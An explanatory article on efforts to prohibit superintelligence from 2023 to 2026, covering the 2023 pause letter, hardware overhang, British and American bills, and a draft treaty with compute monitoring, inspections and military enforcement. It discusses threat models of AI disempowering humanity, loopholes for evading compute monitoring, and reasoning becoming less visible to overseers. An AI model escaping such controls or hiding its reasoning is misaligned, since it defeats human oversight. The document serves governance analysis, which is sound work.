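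This reply is persuasive about profit but less so about the claim that prevention must always fail, because many countries gave up nuclear weapons programmes even though those weapons offered as large and quick a military advantage as any in history. The reply also concedes that people can delay a technology, which is all that a moratorium requires. Luke Drago, a technology entrepreneur, replies to Barnett and colleagues that people can also influence which technologies come first. If safety research came before superintelligence, it would matter little that both were inevitable.

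The reply also doesn't rebut Grace's argument about machines that are worthless to their builders, since an advantage matters only if its owner survives to enjoy it. She is plainly right about a system that its makers know to be deadly and to lack benevolence, and refusing to launch it would take less self-denial than giving up the bomb did. But if the system is only suspect, its makers can hope for the profit and disbelieve the danger. The scientists of 1974 did stop work over an unproven danger, but they weren't competing for a prize worth trillions of dollars, and they expected to resume within a year or so.

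## Public calls and bills to prohibit superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers would write shared safety rules with outside experts and could keep improving their existing systems.

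More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk, and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No major developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk publicly introduced xAI, the AI company he had registered in the month the letter appeared. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within the six months, but this was probably due more to how long such models take to build than to the letter.

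In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They continued developing AI despite publicly endorsing this concern.

The letter's critics also disagreed with one another. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and argued in *TIME* for shutting down all large training runs indefinitely. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the harms of existing systems objected that talk of future AI distracted people from discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, thought that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that having them pause a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent.

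### Hardware overhang

Another objection was that AI capabilities could jump when the pause ended. If chip factories kept working during the pause, they would create a hardware overhang, meaning much more computing power than AI developers were using. Altman had made a related argument a month before the letter in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He preferred that progress start early and continue slowly, partly because there would be less unused computing power to drive a sudden leap.

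The size of the jump is easy to estimate. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows by a factor *h* each year during a pause of *T* years. Developers can then increase their largest run at once by a factor of

hᵀ

| Yearly growth during the pause | Jump after 6 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 2.3 times | 58 times |
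| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 9,500 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 16 times | 1 million times |

For comparison, Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. The pause the letter asked for would therefore have produced a small overhang even with very fast growth, while a ten-year moratorium could produce an enormous one.

A pause does not give developers more computing power on any given date than they would have had without it, unless chips somehow accumulate faster while developers are barred from using them for bigger models. The danger is a sudden jump in model size when the pause ends. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a sixteenfold increase normally takes two years, and developers can discover the faults of several models along the way. After a two-year pause, they could make the same increase in a single step, without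 the intermediate models that would have revealed those faults.

There are good replies to this argument. Chip makers invest because AI companies keep buying, so hardware growth would probably slow if companies could not train larger models, although they would still want chips to run existing ones. A regulator could also prevent a jump after a pause by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in other technologies after an interruption and found no clear examples. Altman's own conduct also weakened the argument. In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production, which would greatly increase the stock of hardware.

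The gradual release works only if somebody decides when the pause ends. A moratorium that collapses because one country withdraws would release the whole overhang at once. If the pause allowed research on algorithms, the jump would be larger still. Should better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a two-year pause would multiply the jump by nine.

A US Senate bill from March 2026 would directly reduce the overhang, though this is not its stated aim. The bill, described in the Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The Senate referred it to a committee the day it was introduced, and nothing further has happened.

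### The 2025 Statement and its two conditions

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead. These conditions replace the six-month period of the pause proposed in 2023.

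Its signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. They also include people who agree on little else, such as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 others have signed. The list shows that people across parties and professions share the worry. It is weaker evidence that they agree on policy, because people with very different ideas of a prohibition can sign such a short text.

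Polls show some public support for the Statement. In the institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. In a YouGov poll of British adults for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. In 2023, YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording, while the research organisation Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent.

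The British figures suggest that requiring proof of safety is far more popular than a ban. The American figure of 64 per cent combines the two, so it does not show how many people would still want a ban after a convincing demonstration of safety. Respondents also give up very little by agreeing that a dangerous machine should wait for proof. They would face a harder question if they had to weigh the ban against an earlier cure for cancer, or against a Chinese lead.

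It is unclear whether the two conditions could ever be met. Scientists would have to reach a consensus about a machine that nobody has built, relying on theory and evidence from weaker systems. Many of the people who know most about the leading systems work for the companies that want to build the next ones. A consensus need not be unanimous, so a few determined pessimists could not block it forever, but the Statement does not specify how much agreement is needed or who would judge whether it had been reached. The UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could perhaps report on what researchers believe, but someone else would have to decide whether to permit development on that basis.

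Public support could lag far behind scientific opinion. In a 2015 Pew Research Center comparison, 88 per cent of American scientists thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of the public. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, the first condition would be met, but the lack of public support would keep the prohibition in force for decades. The Statement also doesn't specify whose support counts. A majority in the United States could accept a risk on behalf of countries whose people had rejected it, which is a version of Häggström's objection to Bostrom.

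### The British bill

The first bill to prohibit superintelligence came from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that no country could possess a superintelligence as a weapon, because it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

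ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't include a measure of intelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives the same definition for the bill that Sobel introduced.

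Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime, and so would research that recklessly ignores the risk of producing one. Since nobody can be sure in advance where that point lies, the draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, beginning with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses how much of it, and report any use they suspect is illegal.
- Skills that indicate a system is getting close, such as breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons, when it can do these things without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving them.
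- Accelerants, which so far means automated AI research. Pursuing it would be a crime in itself if the AI chose or materially influenced the aims or methods without a person's prior approval at each stage.

An individual could receive life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever was larger, plus daily fines if it carried on. Courts would normally have to order the destruction of the model, its training data and the hardware. Inspectors could enter business premises and test systems without letting the developer watch. The ban would bind the British state as well as private companies.

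Under the draft, intending the work to bring benefits would be no defence, so nobody could plead Bostrom's case about lives saved. In a trial for recklessness, precautions would count in a developer's favour if they were intended to prevent a superintelligence, but not if they were intended to make one safe. The draft also has no expiry date and no conditions for lifting the ban. It therefore goes further than the Statement and treats superintelligence as something to relinquish, though Parliament could repeal the law.

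The draft's fine for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection. It applies to "an offence under section 13(7)", which only requires a minister to review an assessment, while the offence is in section 13(9). According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel's separate proposal for an emergency shutdown power gives a second definition of superintelligence, as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

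### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that ControlAI advised on the bill.

The American bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system need only meet one of them. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando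 Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, words the first definition differently, requiring a system to exceed human performance across "most domains".

The change matters because AI already matches people at many tasks. Caleb Max, who heads a business-friendly AI association, told reporters that some executives could say they had already crossed the threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. His objection applies mainly to the first definition. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports both his objection and ControlAI's praise for the second definition, which avoids technical predictions about how a superintelligence would work.

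According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the Casar and Sanders bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning those that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie can deceive people, so the law would need a much narrower definition of deception to spare ordinary products.

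Besides the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. According to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

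Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations as the threshold allows. The 2023 letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so this bill, coming three and a half years later, starts at a lower level. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit becomes stricter in effect and systems just below it become more dangerous.

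Unlike the Statement, the bill specifies who decides when to lift the restriction, at least for the pause. But a president who wanted to race could staff the department quickly and approve lenient rules, while a hostile Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to pay for the staff. The bill provides no similar way to lift the permanent ban.

| | Sobel's bill (UK) | Sanders–Casar bill (US) |
|---|---|---|
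| What counts as superintelligence | A system that can seriously damage national security by overcoming state authorities | A system that exceeds people in most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
| What else it restricts | Automated AI research, dangerous skills, large supplies of computing power | Training above 10²⁵ operations, and systems with listed dangerous abilities |
| Heaviest penalty for a person | Life imprisonment | 20 years in prison |
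| Heaviest penalty for a company | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines | Forced dissolution |
| Duty abroad | Seek a worldwide prohibition and hold ministerial meetings twice a year | Seek agreements and use export controls |
| When the ban on superintelligence ends | No end date | Permanent |

The American sponsors call forced dissolution the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means cancelling a company's charter and closing it permanently. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

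Both bills define superintelligence by its capabilities, regardless of whether it cares about people. A sufficiently powerful system would be illegal even if it were perfectly benevolent, and the ban on superintelligence would not cover a weak system even if it were hostile. This has a practical advantage, because inspectors can test a system's capabilities more easily than its motivation. Both bills also go further than even the broad position, because the bans would remain after someone had found a reliable test for benevolence.

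### The bills' prospects

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, these very rarely succeed because Parliament gives them so little time. Its second reading was listed for 13 November 2026, but it would probably go little further without the government's backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did not think a ban was the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) adds in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

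The American bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were in committee in November. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It may have a better chance in the next Congress, because the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. But not all Democrats support 20-year sentences, and Trump could veto the bill.

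Some AI company employees support a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either wonderfully or terribly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, believes the present path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support is informative because a ban would harm their employers, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

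Even some people who worry about superintelligence want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a "more measured approach". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thought the sponsors had overlooked other ways to prevent harm, such as independent organisations that check companies' safety practices. ControlAI has shown its own draft of an American bill to members of both parties in Congress. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this version would ban superintelligence without slowing other AI work for defence or the economy. If such a law left out the pause in the sponsors' bill, it would depend entirely on regulators recognising a dangerous system before its developers had finished it.

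### Would a ban block tools that people need?

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued for an international ban in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He says that nobody has a technical way to keep people in control of machines far more capable than they are, and that research into controlling AI is falling further behind the growth of its abilities. Even if a scientist found a solution, it would protect people only if every developer used it, and a rival company or country could go ahead without it. On this view, safety research cannot replace a prohibition.

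Miotti then argues that a ban is enforceable. Almost all of the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A data centre that trains powerful AI can use as much electricity as a small city, and its construction is visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti warns that the opportunity to enforce a ban will not last, since better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could eventually allow even terrorists to build a superintelligence.

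This is a good argument for acting early. But if the necessary equipment becomes, within a few years, small enough to hide, as Miotti thinks possible, governments will be unable to enforce a permanent ban unless they also stop progress in chips and algorithms. The British draft would partly do this by prohibiting automated AI research, including the use of AI systems to design specialised chips with little human direction.

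A reply that Persuasion published soon afterwards argues that the prediction becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". Somebody could use AI to design a deadly virus, but the same AI might produce a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine. AI might also help people overcome other threats, such as asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies. A ban meant to prevent harmful uses could therefore block beneficial ones.

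Miotti can answer that he wants to ban superintelligence and keep the rest of AI. Scientists can design vaccines with much weaker systems, and NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 without superintelligence. An asteroid more than a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so even a century's delay in preparing for one would carry a risk of only about 1 in 5,000. The objection is stronger against the restrictions on precursors. A system that can design a defence against a new virus without human help may well be able to design the virus, and both bills restrict systems with that ability. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs from AI, but some of them might need the kind of system his bill forbids.

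The reply also disputes three assumptions behind the fear. The first is that intelligence is a single measurable quantity; the reply argues that it is more like beauty or virtue. This is a fair objection to a law that defines superintelligence by comparison with human cognitive performance, as the first American definition does, but not to one that defines it by a machine's ability to defeat the army.

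It also disputes the idea that machines could improve themselves without limit, pointing out that programs have long helped to write other programs and that nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off. That is probably true, but it helps only if the levelling-off happens before the machine can overpower people, and nothing in the argument shows that it would.

Finally, the reply calls it preposterous that machines would form their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity, but the instrumental convergence argument does not require such a decision. The reply also says that anyone can inspect a chatbot's deliberations by clicking on the "thinking" label. This is less reassuring now that newer models can solve more problems without visible reasoning.

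### What governments have said

Both sides of this exchange accept some regulation, as do most governments, but few governments have gone as far as Miotti. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also wants official documents to call AI "superintelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The change would not alter a bill's legal definition, but it could confuse public debate about banning superintelligence while keeping other AI. His vice-president, J.D. Vance, took a different tone with AI companies, saying "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

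China has supported control of AI without endorsing a prohibition. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) also quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to an essay by Amodei. A government could use Guo's words to justify a treaty or to reject one that it thought would preserve an American lead. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi during Xi's visit to Washington that week. Representative Ro Khanna asked only for basic inspections and shared safety standards.

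At the UN, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models. None of these statements supported a ban. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, asking every country to require licensing, impose legal liability, exclude unsafe companies from its market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. Less than a year after its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the institute was prioritizing steps that governments might actually take.

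Hunt had argued in the House of Lords for British leadership, in a question about an international moratorium recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). He believes Britain is well placed to lead because it set early standards for in vitro fertilisation and helped to negotiate several arms treaties. He also cites Hassabis, who said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. A British ban would cover Google DeepMind's laboratories in London, but the draft exempts work done wholly outside the country, so the company could move its research abroad.

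Casar says that people in the technology industry have objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Miotti concedes that a national law cannot stop another country from building superintelligence, and wants a coalition of states to ban it at home and use sanctions and export controls against anyone outside the coalition. A national law would still remove one competitor from the race. It might also make an offer to other countries more believable, since the government making the offer would already have accepted the restriction itself.

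### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The American government has already shown that it can act quickly against a company on its own territory. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. It later publicly released a scaled-back version, Fable 5. By then the government had set up voluntary reviews of new models, but on 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disabled both, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that they returned on 1 July.

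The episode suggests that governments are not helpless. Officials took two of the world's most capable models out of service for almost three weeks without a treaty, a new law or a definition of superintelligence. But they were dealing with a single American company that obeyed and ran its models on computers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the models for anyone to download, a similar order could not have recalled the copies.

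The government also acted after the launch. Its order covered who could use the two models but did not forbid Anthropic to train more powerful ones. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop the training, or at least the first use inside the company. If the dangerous system were Chinese, export controls would help only by making the chips harder to get.

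## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence and how it would be enforced

A British or American ban would not bind a company in a country without one. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a global agreement whose members would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on their territory from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As in the two bills, the ban would apply regardless of the AI's motives. Nobody can tell in advance which project will reach that point, so most of the fifteen articles regulate the computing power, chips and research needed to get there.

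The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its head could immediately tighten or loosen some limits, but a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit a few of them as council members, but the rest would have no vote, even on amendments. Scher and colleagues think this arrangement reflects which countries lead in AI and lets the council act quickly.

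### Limits on training

The draft measures a training run by the number of calculations (FLOP) it takes.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by inspectors, and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned |

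The main ban starts at a tenth of the training compute limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, and about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the compute threshold low because they don't know how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

Before starting a run in the monitored band, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

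Older models need a separate limit because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 of them with more than 10²⁴ operations each and released many for anyone to download. The draft lets people keep using the released models and bans only large modifications to them.

### Locating the chips

Limits on training are useless if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft's unit of computing power is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. A group of *n* such chips completes a run of *F* operations in about

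F / (10¹⁵ · n) seconds

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. The last column below shows when the draft would bring groups of each size under monitoring.

| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
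| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Someone who stayed under its chip threshold would need two years to reach the training limit in the main ban. The limit on retraining older models is much easier to break, because 16 chips reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. A small group could download a strong model and retrain it past the legal limit without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the leading ones, so this loophole matters more than it did when Scher and colleagues wrote.

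Intelligence agencies would start mapping other countries' data centres before the agreement took effect. The largest are easy to find because satellites can see their waste heat and the power lines they need. The chips alone in a centre with 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity, in case somebody had converted one into a data centre.

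To find centres with a few thousand chips, investigators would check the sales records of chip makers and distributors, and interview the technicians who install servers and cooling. To find smaller ones, they would watch the repair trade and smuggling networks, and police might pose as buyers or sellers. Governments could also pay owners to hand chips over. Owners of small groups of chips would keep ownership but move the chips to a monitored centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large centres could stay where they are.

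Finding the smallest groups would be hard because sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. The draft's deadlines are also inconsistent. Its main text gives members 120 days to collect every group above the limit, while the detailed timetable allows two years for groups with fewer than 100 chips. The longer deadline is more realistic.

Some proposals would monitor only new chips because these are expected to far outnumber old ones soon. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If just 10,000 of those stayed hidden, their owner could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in four months.

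### Tracking new chips and checking their use

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and two or three large suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and testing to its place in a declared data centre. A factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic chip industry is an exception to this narrow supply chain, as acknowledged in the draft's commentary.

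The council could also cap yearly production, and the draft bans research into better AI chips. Together these measures would limit the hardware overhang that worries critics of a long pause, though both governments would have to agree to a cap.

Inspectors would then have to check what the monitored chips were doing. The draft combines several methods:

- People and tamper-proof cameras watch the building.
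- Instruments measure its power use, heat and network traffic.
- The operator declares what the chips have computed, and inspectors rerun some of the work to see whether the results match.
- Slow connections between chips make large training runs impractical. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

If these methods can't show that chips aren't being used for forbidden work, the chips must be switched off. Military and intelligence centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the agreement easier to accept but might seem unfair to everyone else.

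The hardest case for enforcement is an existing model that does AI research. Even if inspectors find no training run, the computers they inspect may be running a model that is inventing better algorithms. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is now out of date, since AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. An agreement signed today would need the controls on running models that the draft was meant to avoid.

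Most of these claims about verification come from Scher and colleagues, and nobody has yet run such a system. Outside evidence is strongest for the first step, since researchers have used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre. The evidence is more mixed for checks on the chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that mechanisms built into chips would take two to five years to develop if they had to resist a capable state cheating in secret, though weaker versions might take months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they rely on on-site inspectors.

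### What better algorithms do to the threshold

The effect of better algorithms on a fixed limit is easy to calculate. Suppose that developers need *a* times fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability. After *t* years, a run at the legal limit achieves what

10²⁴ · aᵗ

operations would have achieved at the start. The draft takes *a* to be 3. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has since put it at about 6.

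| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What 10²⁴ operations are worth after 3 years | Time until 10²⁴ does the work of 10²⁶ | H100s needed after 3 years to match 16 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 48 years | 12 |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 11 years | 5 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 0.6 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 years | 0.07 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which makes that figure a useful marker. At sixfold progress, the largest training run the draft allows would produce a model as capable as those in under three years. Soon afterwards, 16 unmonitored chips could produce one with a year of training. To keep up, the technical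 body would have to lower the ban to about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than the draft now lets anyone use without reporting it. It would also have to monitor ordinary gaming computers.

This is why the draft restricts research as well. If the limit stays at 10²⁴ operations, permitted runs would remain less capable than today's 10²⁶-operation runs for 20 years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 26 per cent a year. How long the agreement could last therefore depends more on the research ban than on the threshold. This calculation assumes that improvements found in large runs work equally well in small ones, which may be too pessimistic. But an average rate also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the draft's rate. A similar discovery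 during a moratorium might give regulators little warning.

Kaplan's account supports the draft's emphasis on algorithms, which he says account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also says that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Regulators who relied on such estimates to choose a limit might set it too high. But he still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, monitoring chips would also slow the search for better algorithms, because a secret team with 16 H100s could test its ideas only on a small scale.

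### Detecting forbidden research

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, new methods of making AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which are prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

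Scher and colleagues think detection is feasible because few people can do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. An employee who reported a violation would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum abroad.

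Inspectors would also see the code for permitted training runs and notice any technique that wasn't on the approved list. The technical body would test the finished models. If models trained with the same number of operations kept getting better, somebody was probably still improving the algorithms.

Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each of *n* people in a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

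1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance is 86 per cent for 199 people, the number of authors on the paper describing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and 5 per cent for five people. The true figures may be lower because real projects choose discreet staff and frighten them. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed, particularly if they were working on an alternative to today's neural networks.

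Any member can ask for a challenge inspection when intelligence points to a hidden site. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. The weakness is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The country being inspected must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

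Both governments on the council would still have their own spies and satellites, along with the monitors already inside declared data centres. But the draft's formal procedure works best against countries that aren't on the council, and the two council members are the countries most likely to have a serious secret project. Letting each member order a few inspections without the other's consent would be a simple improvement, though both might refuse to sign an agreement that allowed it.

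### What happens to a state that refuses

A country that stayed outside the agreement would first lose its suppliers. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, whereas countries that joined could keep both under supervision. If it built a dangerous project anyway, the pressure would increase:

1. Members impose sanctions, restrict its assets, ban its officials from travelling and appeal to the UN Security Council.
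2. They sabotage the project with cyberattacks, or intercept and seize its chips.
3. As a last resort, they destroy the hardware by military force.

Any member could take the second and third steps on its own if it had credible evidence that a state was building superintelligence or was about to start. In an emergency it could skip the first step. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's consent.

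Scher and colleagues justify these attacks as self-defence, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They state the threat in the treaty so that nobody misjudges it. However, a country that never signed has not promised to accept a missile strike without retaliating. The threat is credible against a weak state with one large data centre, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that the agreement aims to make unnecessary.

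A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines, and it would still face attack if it resumed the work. A government that has decided to race has little reason to obey these conditions. The draft's authors acknowledge that it is better at detecting secret violations than at stopping open defiance. A state that seized a million H100s on its own soil could complete a run of 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times larger than those of most 2026 Claude models, in about four months.

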